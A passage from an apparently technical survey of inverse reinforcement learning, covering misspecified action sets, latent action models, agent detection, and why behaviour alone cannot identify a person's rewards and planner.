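The answer also depends on how the learner lists the options. Suppose the button is within reach, but the learner lists ten different ways of not pressing it, such as reading or looking out of the window, and sees her reading. The Boltzmann formula gives each listed option its own share of the probability, so the answer rises from 0.09 to 0.27. With a hundred ways of not pressing, it is 0.46. A very detailed action set can therefore make the observation almost uninformative. Dividing time more finely can have the opposite effect. If the learner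 splits the same wait into two steps and treats each as a separate choice of whether to press, the answer drops below 0.01. A model that allows her to press later would weaken this effect, but the strength of the evidence would still depend on the length of a step.

### Misspecified actions, information and plans

The alarm is an example of a problem that Steinhardt and Evans describe in an essay on misspecified models in inverse reinforcement learning. If a learner wrongly treats an action as available to someone, it may conclude that she strongly prefers not to take it. They warn more generally that a learner can predict recorded behaviour well and still be wrong about the values behind it.

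Recognising the actions is itself difficult. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video of two pilots flying a plane. The frames jump forward in time, and an action may be as slight as a nudge of the controls or a nod. If someone attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex, it is unclear whether the blow reveals anything about his values. An off-the-shelf action classifier would build in an answer to this question. The learner couldn't correct that answer from the data, because it never observes the mental processes that connect the pilot's values to his actions.

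They conclude that inverse reinforcement learning needs curated data. A website, for instance, can store what was on the user's screen and every click. But such logs leave out people who rarely use computers and contain little about preferences for physical activities.

A learner may also be wrong about what the person knows. The closed café in the previous section is based on one of their examples. In another, someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work, perhaps because she believes in it, picked up the wrong pill, or wants its side effects. Forgetting can also mislead a learner. If it sees the keystrokes of a person who keeps forgetting her password, it might infer that she enjoys resetting it. POMDP belief states don't easily represent this kind of forgetting, since people forget some strings of characters and remember others.

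A learner with the wrong model of human decisions can badly misinterpret procrastination. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a case in which Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task. Working lowers her utility by 1, and finishing brings a reward R that shrinks slightly with delay. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. One learner assumed that Alice is rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she completed it on the last day, the learner treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started. A second learner allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to immediate unpleasantness, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

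Inferring long-term plans requires long records of each person, but most data consists of short glimpses of many people. An internet service may record a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam she passes or the job she gets afterwards. Even a complete record may not be enough. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes she simply enjoys boring tasks would predict her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal and a few mistakes about how the task leads to it could easily do worse.

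Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect the details of her work to reveal its purpose, but they point out that simple models of word sequences long predicted text better than models based on grammatical structure. They suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the goal, such as what happens on day 100, though the learner would have to know which predictions those are.

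### Watching the bottle instead of the hand

One way to deal with missing actions is to look only at their effects. In *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations*, Das, Bechtle and colleagues (2020) taught a robot arm to place a bottle on a shelf from a single video of a person doing it. A neural network reduces each frame to four keypoints, which are positions in the image where the training pictures vary most. To get keypoints on the object and not the arm, they trained the network on clips in which the robot held an object and turned only its last joint. The robot then learned from its own movements how changes in its joint angles move the keypoints.

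The learner takes the keypoints in the last frame of the video as the target. It learns a cost, which is a weighted sum of the squared distances between the current keypoints and the target. An inner loop plans robot movements that reduce this cost. An outer loop adjusts the weights until the planned path of the keypoints resembles the path in the video. In the video, the person moved the bottle across and then down, and the learned weights emphasised horizontal distance early and vertical distance later.

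On the real robot, the two cost functions whose weights could change over time worked well. When the arm started roughly where the person had, its mean squared distances to the target were 6.1 and 4.3 with these functions, compared with 27.0 with equal weights and 41.0 with learned weights that stayed constant. The function with constant learned weights worked well when the arm started closer to the shelf. Facebook AI's *Teaching AI to manipulate objects using visual demos* (2021) describes this as the first use of model-based inverse reinforcement learning from visual demonstrations on a physical robot.

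Das and colleagues' method doesn't infer what the person's hand did or model what else the person could have done, since it plans only over the robot's own joint movements. It copies the final position from the video, so it infers how to get there more than what the person wanted. It would learn almost nothing from a woman who sits still and leaves an alarm alone. It also assumes that the camera films from the robot's point of view.

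*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) keeps the actions and treats them as hidden data. The learner has to get past a patrolling robot that it can see only part of the time, so it also listens to the robot's movements. It estimates the hidden states and actions using its current guess at the reward, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats. This requires an observation model, which specifies how likely each sound is for each state and action. An engineer could measure these probabilities for a patrol robot, but an observation model for a person would have to relate every decision to how it appears on camera.

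### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

Sometimes the learner arrives after the person has finished acting. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, show that the state of a room can still be evidence about the preferences of someone who has lived in it. If a vase stands intact in a busy passage, the person probably took care to avoid it. Their learner considers everything that could have happened before it arrived:

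P(s₀ | R) = Σ P(past, s₀ | R), with the sum running over all pasts that end in the observed state s₀.

A reward R is plausible if a Boltzmann-rational person who pursued it would often have left the room as it is now. Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would have a 10% chance of breaking it each time she crossed the room, and someone who cared would never break it. After 20 crossings, the vase would still be intact with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12, if the person didn't care about it. If the two cases were equally likely at the start, seeing the vase intact lowers the probability that she doesn't care to 0.11. After a single crossing, that probability would still be 0.47, so the learner needs to know how long she has been there.

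Shah and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds. In one, the learner saw two apples in a basket that had been empty, inferred that Alice wanted apples harvested, and continued the harvest. In another, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone. The learner couldn't tell whether Alice wanted the train to run or disliked having batteries around, but it put the remaining battery into the train because either preference favored doing so. The learner did worse when it assumed that Alice had been acting for 100 steps, because the train could still be running only if she had waited until step 98 to insert the battery.

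The method failed on a vase far from Alice's route. She would have left it intact whatever she wanted, so the learner inferred nothing about it, and the robot broke it on the way to its own goal. This is the same as the alarm problem, because an intact vase is evidence of what she wanted only if she had an opportunity to break it. The learner could judge her opportunities because the designers had supplied the dynamics, along with hand-written features of each state. Without the dynamics, it could hardly tell which features of the room a person had caused.

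Listing every possible past is feasible only in tiny worlds. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) describes a version that samples likely pasts instead. One network predicts which action led to the current state, another predicts the state before that action, and the learner alternates between them to work backwards. It then runs its current policy forwards and changes the reward to favour features more common in the backward runs than in the forward ones. The features also come from a neural network.

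The algorithm learned to balance a simulated two-legged "cheetah" on its front leg from one or a few snapshots of the pose, though the cheetah's head sometimes touched the ground. The researchers judged this from videos because they had no true reward to compare with. The snapshots contain some information about movement because they include speeds as well as positions. The learner also had a simulator of the environment, and it controlled the same body as the demonstrator, so it had the demonstrator's action set from the start.

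### Choosing from a list of candidate actions

In *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Dong and Wang (2024) treat the action set as one of the unknowns. The learner has the demonstrator's policy, which may contain mistakes, and a list of candidates for each missing part of the MDP. If one action is unknown, each candidate gets a variable that is 1 if it is the missing action and 0 if not, and exactly one variable must be 1. The method then looks for an optimal policy as close as possible to the demonstrator's. It handles unknown states the same way.

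In one test, an agent crossed a grid of 25 squares from the lower left to the upper right. The learner was given the actions "up", "left" and "down", and had to infer whether the fourth was "right" or a diagonal move. In another test, it had to infer which of two covered squares was blocked. It was correct in both tests, even when the record contained the wrong action in four of the squares.

Choosing between two candidates is much easier than working out what a person in a room can do. The learner also knew the transition probabilities for every candidate. To allow for mistakes, the algorithm tries every way of replacing the recorded actions in a given number of states. For four states on this grid, that is about 3.2 million combinations. Dong and Wang add that several answers may still fit equally well, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

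### Learning action labels from video

A *latent action model* needs no list of candidates because it creates its own action labels from video. It consists of two networks. The inverse model takes two successive frames, o and o', and outputs a code z. The forward model takes o and z and predicts o'. The two are trained together to reduce the squared error of this prediction. Designers usually make the code much smaller than a frame, hoping that it will contain only the change between the frames and that this change will correspond to the action.

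Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed a simplified version in which both models are linear. If the changes are uncorrelated with the current frame, training amounts to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. The code therefore captures the largest changes, whatever caused them. Suppose that in the care home, the woman's hand causes changes with variance 1 and the curtain causes changes with variance 4. If the code is a single number, encoding the hand leaves an error of 4 and encoding the curtain leaves an error of 1, so the model will encode the curtain.

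A second result is that if a demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the forward model can predict the next frame without the code, so the code doesn't need to contain the action. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend training on more random behaviour, which is particularly awkward for inferring goals because consistent choices are usually the best evidence of what someone wants.

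Experiments with larger models confirm the difficulty. Most use simulated robots, whose true actions are known, and measure how much of the action the code contains by fitting a linear map from the code to the true action. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025), Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues played videos behind the robots, shook the camera and changed the robots' colours. Under these conditions, the widely copied model LAPO was less useful for training a policy than simply imitating a few labelled examples. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) reports that LAPO's performance fell by a factor of 2.7 with moving backgrounds and 4.4 with all the distractions together.

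Nikulin and colleagues improved the codes by a factor of eight, partly by no longer requiring the model to reproduce every pixel, but the resulting policies were still only slightly better than simple imitation. Using true action labels for about 2.5% of the data while the model learned its codes helped much more. It raised performance by a factor of 4.2 on average, to almost half of what imitation achieves when all the data is labeled. Showing the model where the agent is can also help. In *Segment to Focus* (2026), off-the-shelf software that outlines objects was enough to produce codes that varied smoothly with the robot's true controls, while the codes of LAPO and another model formed tangled clusters.

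A code may also contain a partial copy of the next frame. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, prove for linear models that the code must contain background information from the next frame if the background varies enough. They also tested a large robot-learning model on pairs of videos that showed the same movement by robots of different appearance. They computed a code from a first frame with robot A and a next frame with robot B, then used that code in the forward model to predict robot A's next frame. The prediction looked like robot B, whereas a code containing only the movement would have produced an image of robot A. The prediction was 7.3 decibels worse than normal when compared with robot A, or about five times the squared error, but only 1.9 decibels worse when compared with robot B.

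Some models may copy the next frame more than others. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) tests for copying by joining the start of one video to the end of another, because only a model that copies the next frame could predict what follows the cut. It reports little copying in its own models. Codes from one video also transferred to another with only a small increase in error, for both human activities and navigation. This shows that a code has a similar meaning in different videos, but not that it matches what the person was doing.

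The remedies that Lee and colleagues analyse all make the code less sensitive to the background. Their theory assumes that the demonstrator's actions don't depend on the background, which is reasonable for a robot arm on a table, but people often respond to their surroundings. If the woman reaches for the remote control because of what is on television, a learner that has discarded the television picture has lost the information that explains her action.

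Even perfect codes would not show which actions are available to a person. *CLAW* (2026) reports the best overall performance among the latent action methods it compares, but its main stated limitation is that the model learns what transitions look like, not which ones are permitted. Such a model might generate a convincing video of the woman pressing an alarm that she can't reach. The codes for a person's decisions also seem hard to check, because there is no log of the true decisions to compare them with.

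These approaches differ most in where the learner gets the options that the demonstrator didn't take:

| Approach | Starting information | What the learner infers | Source of the options not taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | One video, the robot's learned dynamics | Weights in a cost | The robot's own movements |
| Shahryari and Doshi | Noisy sounds, an observation model | States, actions, reward | The designer's model |
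| Shah and colleagues | One state, known dynamics, features | Possible pasts, reward | The known dynamics |
| Lindner and Shah | One or a few states, a simulator | Likely pasts, features, reward | The simulator |
| Dong and Wang | A full policy, candidate actions or states | The missing parts, reward | The list of candidates |
| Latent action models | Video, sometimes a few action labels | Codes for changes | None |

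### Finding the agents in a scene

In all of these approaches, a person has chosen which part of the world is the demonstrator. A learner that made this choice itself would need a criterion for what counts as an agent. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) bases one on how simply a goal explains a system's behaviour. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which the goal of reaching the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when cold" and the goal "stay near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a neural network that plays Go well, the goal of winning is a far shorter description than a list of the network's weights.

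To make this precise, they compute the probability of the observed behaviour under two broad hypotheses. A *device* maps inputs directly to outputs, while an *agent* chooses outputs that serve a goal, with occasional mistakes. With even prior odds,

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)).

In their test world, a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. If it is an agent, it wants one of the balloons, and every error rate is equally likely in advance. If it is a device, it reacts to its last move and to whatever is directly ahead. Suppose the triangle moves ten steps in a straight line over empty floor to the red balloon, and away from the others. The formulas give this path a probability of about 1/44 if the triangle is an agent and 1/880 if it is a device, so it is an agent with probability 0.95. But a ball that happened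 to roll towards the balloon would get the same score, because this set of devices gives no special weight to continuing in the same direction.

The result therefore depends on which devices the learner considers and the prior probability it assigns to each. If it considers every computer program, some of the devices are planners, and any agent can also be described as a device by adding a fixed length to its description. Orseau and colleagues note that penalising slow programs reduces this problem but can make almost everything look like an agent. They also assume a clearly identified system with known inputs, outputs and time steps, so someone must separate the woman from the curtain and record what each did before using their criterion to compare the two.

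Under Kenton and colleagues' causal criterion, as reported in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), an agent is a system that would change its policy if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently. Suppose an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room. A person who found out would stop switching it on when the room is cold, but an ordinary thermostat would continue, so the thermostat isn't an agent by this definition. Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents* (2022) provides algorithms that turn the results of such experiments into a causal graph, and then into a diagram that shows which variables are decisions.

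This criterion can distinguish the rolling ball from a walker. If someone moves the balloon and the walker can see it, the walker will turn and the ball won't. But the criterion requires experiments, which a learner with only a video can't run, or at least lucky accidents such as a lift with swapped buttons. Vanessa Kosoy proposes looking for agents within the learner's hypotheses about the world.

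### Agents without sharp boundaries

*Embedded Agency* (2019) questions whether there is a precise boundary between an agent and its environment. In its example, Alexei plays a video game and interacts with it only through a screen and a controller, so his observations and actions are well defined. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change, is made of the same kind of material as everything around her, and has no well-defined input and output channels. Most theories of rational action, including those behind inverse reinforcement learning, assume an agent like Alexei, but the people a learner observes are like Emmy.

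The exact boundary may not matter for many purposes. If a woman buys milk because it is on her shopping list, the learner can treat the list as part of her memory or as something she reads, and either way it can infer that she wanted milk. But in the example of the shaking hand, the boundary did change the inferred goal. One could compare boundaries by how well each predicts the video, but moving the boundary also changes which events count as actions, and therefore what the model has to predict.

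The action set has a related problem. If the learner modeled the woman's brain well enough to be certain that she would leave the alarm alone, it could not calculate what would happen if she pressed it, because conditioning on an event of probability zero means dividing by zero. The Boltzmann formula avoids this by giving every listed option some probability, but it still requires someone to list the options first.

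A small probability doesn't guarantee sensible answers either. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent therefore expects turning right to go badly, because its circuits would then be damaged. A learner could make a similar mistake about the alarm. If only residents who were already gravely ill had ever pressed it, pressing it would often precede a death in the records, and the learner might conclude that the woman is wise not to press it.

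## What behaviour cannot reveal even with unlimited data

Even a learner that has overcome every obstacle described so far may be unable to tell what the demonstrator wants. Such a learner has an accurate record of her actions, knows what else she could have done and what she knew at the time, and has watched her long enough to know the probability of every action in every state.

Even with unlimited data, an agent's goals can remain ambiguous to a learner that knows the agent's *planner*, the process, rational or not, that turns goals into behaviour. This is because several reward functions can lead the same planner to the same behaviour. If the planner is unknown, the learner can also explain the behaviour by combining different goals with a different degree of competence. Watching the agent in new environments can remove most of the ambiguity when the planner is known, but it can't identify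 an unknown planner.

### Moving reward from one moment to another

In the two rooms with γ = 0.9, suppose a woman gets a reward of 1 for every step she spends in B and 0 for every step in A. An alternative theory is that she gets 9 whenever she enters B, loses 9 whenever she leaves it, and gets nothing for staying where she is. The discounted totals are:

| Starting room and plan | Likes being in B | Likes entering B, dislikes leaving |
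|---|---|---|
| A: stay there | 0 | 0 |
| A: move to B and stay | 9 | 9 |
| B: stay there | 10 | 0 |
| B: move to A and stay | 1 | −9 |

If she starts in A, both theories give the same totals. If she starts in B, the alternative theory lowers every total by 10, so the difference between any two plans' totals stays the same. She would therefore behave the same way under both theories, whether she is optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

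This is *potential shaping*, which also explained why example answers can't show which word of a sentence deserves the credit. For any function Φ of the state, it turns a reward R₁ into

R₂(s, a, s') = R₁(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

In the example, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. The shaping adds an amount when she arrives in a state and subtracts it one step later, so over a whole trajectory everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state, which she can't influence.

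Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) recounts. So the ambiguity is harmless as long as the reward depends on where she actually ends up and the discount factor stays the same. But many algorithms, including GenPQR, define the reward on the state and action alone, so the reward they infer can mislead once circumstances change, as it did when the door jammed.

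*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows exactly which changes to a reward preserve the ranking of all policies in a given environment. They are potential shaping, multiplying by a positive constant, and redistributing reward among the possible next states so that the average for each state and action stays the same. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward for transitions that never happen in that environment. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds that only shaping and redistribution leave Boltzmann-rational behaviour unchanged. A learner with the right planner and unlimited data can therefore find out how the demonstrator's reward ranks every policy in the environment where it watched her, but not how that reward values transitions that are impossible there.

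### A second environment or a second discount factor

Cao and colleagues study demonstrators who follow the soft policy of maximum causal entropy IRL, with rewards that depend on the state and action. They prove that for any value function the learner picks, exactly one reward explains the policy. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) of them, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n remain undetermined. In the two-room example, the reward consists of four numbers and the policy supplies two.

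A second demonstrator with a different discount factor can help distinguish rewards that produce the same behaviour in the first. Suppose the learner can't tell whether people value being in B at 1 or value heading for B at 0.9. With γ = 0.9, people would head for B 71% of the time in either case. Now the learner watches someone who has the same reward but is less patient, with γ = 0.5. If this person values being in B, they would head there only 62% of the time, because that reward arrives one step after the decision and is now discounted more. If they value heading for B, the figure would still be 71%, because that reward arrives at once. A jammed door would also separate the two explanations, because someone who wants to be in B has no reason to keep trying the door.

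Cao and colleagues prove that a learner can identify a reward up to a constant by observing two demonstrators who share it, if their discount factors or environments differ enough. They differ enough when any change to the reward, apart from adding a constant, would alter at least one demonstrator's policy. If they differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The learner must also know both discount factors, both environments and how randomly the demonstrators act.

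A single environment can be enough if the reward depends only on the state. This is why, in the first section, the learner could recover the difference in value between A and B from one demonstrator. But one environment isn't always enough. Suppose steps alternate between day and night, whatever the demonstrator does. Adding c to all daytime rewards and subtracting c/γ from all night-time rewards changes no decision, so the learner can never tell from her behaviour whether she prefers days to nights.

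### Learning from a series of tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) describes a learner that observes the same person in many tasks. Her reward in task t is θ + R_t. The first term, θ, assigns a number to each state and represents what she always cares about, such as her health or being polite to other drivers. The second, R_t, is the known reward for that task, such as parking the car. The learner tries to infer θ.

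This is easy if the learner can design the tasks. It builds an environment where she can either stay in her current room forever or leave for a reference room worth 0, and then varies R_t. Suppose she values the kitchen at 0.3, and the learner knows only that the value is between −1 and 1. With no extra reward she stays, so the value is at least 0. When the learner subtracts 0.5 per step for staying, she leaves, so the value is at most 0.5. When it subtracts 0.25, she stays, so the value is at least 0.25. Each task halves the range, and seven tasks bring the error below 0.01. The learner can search for the values of all the rooms at the same time, so the number of tasks doesn't depend on the number of rooms.

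In a more realistic version, the tasks arrive in an arbitrary order that the learner doesn't control. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and if the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person objects and demonstrates what she would have done. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) of candidate values for θ and acts on the one at the centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner encloses the other half in a new, smaller ellipsoid. If θ contains d unknown numbers, the learner makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes, which is about 1,065 for d = 10 and ε = 0.1. Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case, any learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d log(1/ε).

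The bound limits mistakes but doesn't guarantee that the learner finds θ. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never surprise the demonstrator again, while learning nothing more about what she wants. The approach also assumes that she demonstrates optimal behaviour and notices when the learner's policy isn't good enough.

### Many pairs of goals and planners

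Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the learner knows the planner. They treat a planner p as a function that takes a reward R and returns a policy. The demonstrator is a pair (p, R), but the learner observes only the policy π = p(R). If a woman walks to the kitchen and drinks a coffee, at least four kinds of pair fit:

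- She likes coffee and plans sensibly.
- She hates coffee and plans so badly that she does the opposite of what she should.
- She has no preferences, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- She gets a reward for each movement she makes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

The pair in which she hates coffee comes from a general method. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward and then runs p. Two reversals cancel, so (−p, −R) gives the same policy as (p, R) in every possible environment. Observing her in new environments therefore doesn't help tell the two pairs apart.

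Every reward fits a person's behaviour, since the planner that turns her reward into actions may ignore the reward altogether. This matters for a machine designed to help her. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward under which its shortfall is at least half of the largest shortfall possible.

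Preferring simple explanations, the usual response to having too many, does little to single out the right planner p and reward R. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Adding one short instruction, "apply p to R", to any pair that fits the behaviour gives the policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest such pair. A few more short instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as the one whose planner ignores the reward or the one that rewards each movement. These pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two changes of sign, so those two pairs also have nearly the same complexity.

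### How strong the argument is

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the intended pair can't be much simpler than the degenerate ones. They also argue, without a proof, that it is considerably more complex, because a sensible account of someone's planner has to include the exact size of her biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also differ between cultures, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. These are good reasons to expect a long description, but even without them, simplicity gives the learner no reason to choose the intended pair unless it is simpler than the others.

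The phrase "not much simpler" is the weaker point. Complexity depends on the programming language, and the proof allows a difference of a few instructions. Under a prior that halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit, a difference of ten bits gives odds of 1,024 to 1. A language could therefore strongly favour the intended pair. One could even design a language in which a single symbol stands for that pair, but the designer would then have supplied the answer. In an ordinary language, there is little reason to expect a large gap in complexity between a goal and its opposite, because a program that picks the worst action is about as short as one that picks the best.

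The argument also assumes that the learner has only behaviour to learn from. The learner could ask the woman whether she likes coffee, but her answer is also behaviour, and someone who always does the opposite of what she should might also say the opposite of what she means. To learn from her answer, the learner has to assume that people usually tell the truth about what they like.

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about people's rewards or planners that it can't derive from observation. They point out that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. By the same argument, people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

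Such assumptions don't have to be very detailed. Suppose the learner assumes only that people do better than chance by their own standards. This rules out the explanations that the woman hates coffee or has no preferences. It doesn't rule out that she gets a reward for each movement she makes, since by that standard everything she does is perfect. But if the learner also assumes that her reward stays the same when her surroundings change, it can test this explanation. If someone puts a chair in her way, she will walk around it to the coffee machine, although the reward for her old movements would have led her into the chair.

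### Learning people's biases from data

A learner can try to learn the planner instead of assuming one, as Rohin Shah and colleagues attempted in 2019. Mindermann and Armstrong, who cite an early version of that work, describe two assumptions that made it possible. One was that the planner is close to noisily rational, so the learner starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit the behaviour. The other was that the learner can study the planner on examples before inferring unknown rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner and the reward in separate steps involves significant practical difficulties.

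Reddy and colleagues likewise used tasks with known goals to estimate people's false beliefs. In both cases, outside information about the planner or the goals made the problem solvable, as one would expect from Mindermann and Armstrong's argument.

Other researchers build specific biases into the model. People tend to discount the future hyperbolically, which makes them especially impatient about immediate rewards, and they often avoid risks that a standard model would accept. Skalse and Abate list IRL methods that allow for each of these biases. They also report experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the planner led to large errors in the inferred reward, but improving the model reduced them. This is encouraging, although nobody expects a complete model of how people make decisions.

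### How wrong the planner can be

A learner that is slightly wrong about the planner might still be roughly right about the reward. Skalse and Abate (2022) analyse which errors are tolerable. The learner assumes a planner f, but the demonstrator uses g. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward R_h such that f(R_h) = g(R), where R is the true reward. The error is tolerable if R_h always ranks policies in the same order as R.

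They prove that this holds only when g acts as f would act on an equivalent reward. Of the three changes to the reward that preserve the ranking of policies, shaping and redistribution have no effect on a Boltzmann-rational planner's behaviour. Only multiplication by a positive constant can change it, and this is the same as changing β. A learner can therefore be wrong only about how carefully the demonstrator chooses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the corresponding result for maximum causal entropy, where the learner can be wrong only about the weight on randomness.

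The model of a perfectly optimal demonstrator does even worse. Suppose the learner only has to infer a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Changing the reward without changing its optimal policies does not affect an optimal demonstrator who chooses evenly among her best actions, so the learner would not be safe with any other planner g.

For example, suppose a woman can have a plain coffee now, which she values at 1, or a better one in two steps, which she values at 2. With γ = 0.5, the better coffee is worth only 0.5 to her now, so she usually takes the plain one. A learner that knows the value of the plain coffee but wrongly assumes γ = 0.9 matches the difference in value between her options by solving 1 − 0.81y = 0.5, and gets a value y of about 0.62 for the better coffee. It predicts her choices perfectly. But if it could serve either coffee immediately, it would serve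 the plain one, which she values half as much as the other.

The 2024 paper measures how large such errors can be. Skalse and Abate remove shaping and redistribution from the two rewards being compared, scale them to the same size, and then measure the distance between them. This distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if one is the opposite of the other. Ordinary numerical distance is a poor measure because a very small reward is close to its own opposite, while a reward and a thousand times that reward are far apart but rank policies the same way. The paper concludes that very mild errors in the planner can cause very large errors in the reward.

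The two rooms show how this can happen. With β = 1, someone who values B above A by 0.01 heads for B 50.2% of the time, and someone who values A above B by 0.01 does so 49.8% of the time. Their behaviour is almost identical, but their rewards are at distance 1. This also suggests that the result is limited, because the measure scales every reward to the same size and so counts a mistake about a barely noticeable preference as much as a mistake about a strong one. Both the theorems and the measure concern the worst case, and they don't show how often a realistic model of a person would be badly wrong about something she cares about.

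### Acting on a set of possible rewards

If the data leaves many rewards possible, the learner can account for all of them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from this feasible reward set and a particular use for the reward, such as planning or predicting a preference. The learner chooses the answer with the smallest worst-case error over the set and reports that error, which shows whether the data was informative enough for the intended use.

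In a small simulation, Alice moves along a road and values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The learner has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the true answer is 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the possible answers ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. The learner chose the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward from the set of possible rewards could have doubled that error. But the range includes both positive and negative numbers, so the learner still couldn't determine which way Alice would rather steer.

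This approach helps with ambiguity only when the planner is known. If the set of possible rewards had to include the negative of every reward in it, the set would be symmetric around zero, and the learner would always return zero, however much data it had.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* handles imperfect planners by assuming that each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible by no more than a declared bound. Suppose one person always drinks tea, with a bound of 0.1, and another always drinks coffee, with a bound of 0.02. If both have the same reward, coffee can be better than tea by at most 0.1, and tea better than coffee by at most 0.02. Each additional demonstrator either narrows this range or leaves it unchanged.

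*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proves that, with enough varied demonstrators, the learner can recover rewards under which the best policy is optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to it. Maximum entropy methods can fail in such cases because they tend to give a high reward to whatever people do often. But the guarantee requires every declared bound to be true. If the tea drinker's shortfall is really 0.3, which exceeds the declared bound, the learner will rule out the correct reward. The bounds are normative assumptions, and setting them correctly requires knowing how badly people choose before the learner has inferred what they want.

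### One life that never repeats

Most of these remedies require more than one history, situations that recur exactly, or a learner that can choose what happens to the person next. A person's ordinary life provides none of these.

Cao and colleagues estimate a policy by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. If each state is a whole history, no state recurs, so every count is 0 or 1 and "unlimited data" can only mean one very long history. The learner again needs a rule for applying evidence about one situation to others.

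In the two-room example, the learner could rule out potential shaping by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. This no longer works when the states are histories. A history contains all the shorter histories that led to it, so the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends only on the new history s'. The learner therefore can't tell whether someone enjoyed a meal or enjoyed looking forward to it. But shaping changes the total for a complete history only by a constant, so it matters little if the learner is inferring a utility function, which scores whole histories without dividing the score between moments.

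The learner can't create a second environment, but a person's environment sometimes changes, as when a lift breaks down, a shop closes, or the person moves to another city. If the learner assumes that the person's goals stayed the same, it can compare their behaviour before and after. These changes may not provide enough variety, however. Amin and colleagues show that if every option in an environment has the same amount of some combination of features, no choice among those options can reveal how much the person values that combination. For example, the behaviour of a woman who has never been able to afford to travel may not reveal whether she would like to.

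Their learner for tasks in an arbitrary order carries over best to general environments, because its limit on mistakes holds even if no task repeats. But it still needs a fixed, finite number of unknowns, a person who checks each proposal, and a fresh start after every mistake. The worst-case approach of Lazzati and Metelli is also well defined for any set of possible goals, though the set may be so large that the guaranteed error is seldom small.

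The ambiguity between goals and planners is as serious in a general environment as in a two-room one. Mindermann and Armstrong note that their setting covers behaviour that depends on the past, since a state can contain the whole history. The assumption that people do better than chance by their own standards also carries over, because it doesn't require situations to repeat. But such assumptions are much harder to make precise in a general environment. A learner can infer someone's biases from examples only if it already knows the goals of the tasks in them. Nobody can specify how far a person falls short of the best possible life without knowing what that life is.

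## Inference over all computable environments

A learner that can't assume states, resets or labelled actions still needs a set of hypotheses to choose from. One very large set is all the environments that a computer program can simulate. This set is broad enough that nobody has to decide in advance which past events matter. Studying such a learner with unlimited computing power also helps to identify the difficulties in inverse reinforcement learning that faster machines won't remove.

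### Histories, programs and AIXI

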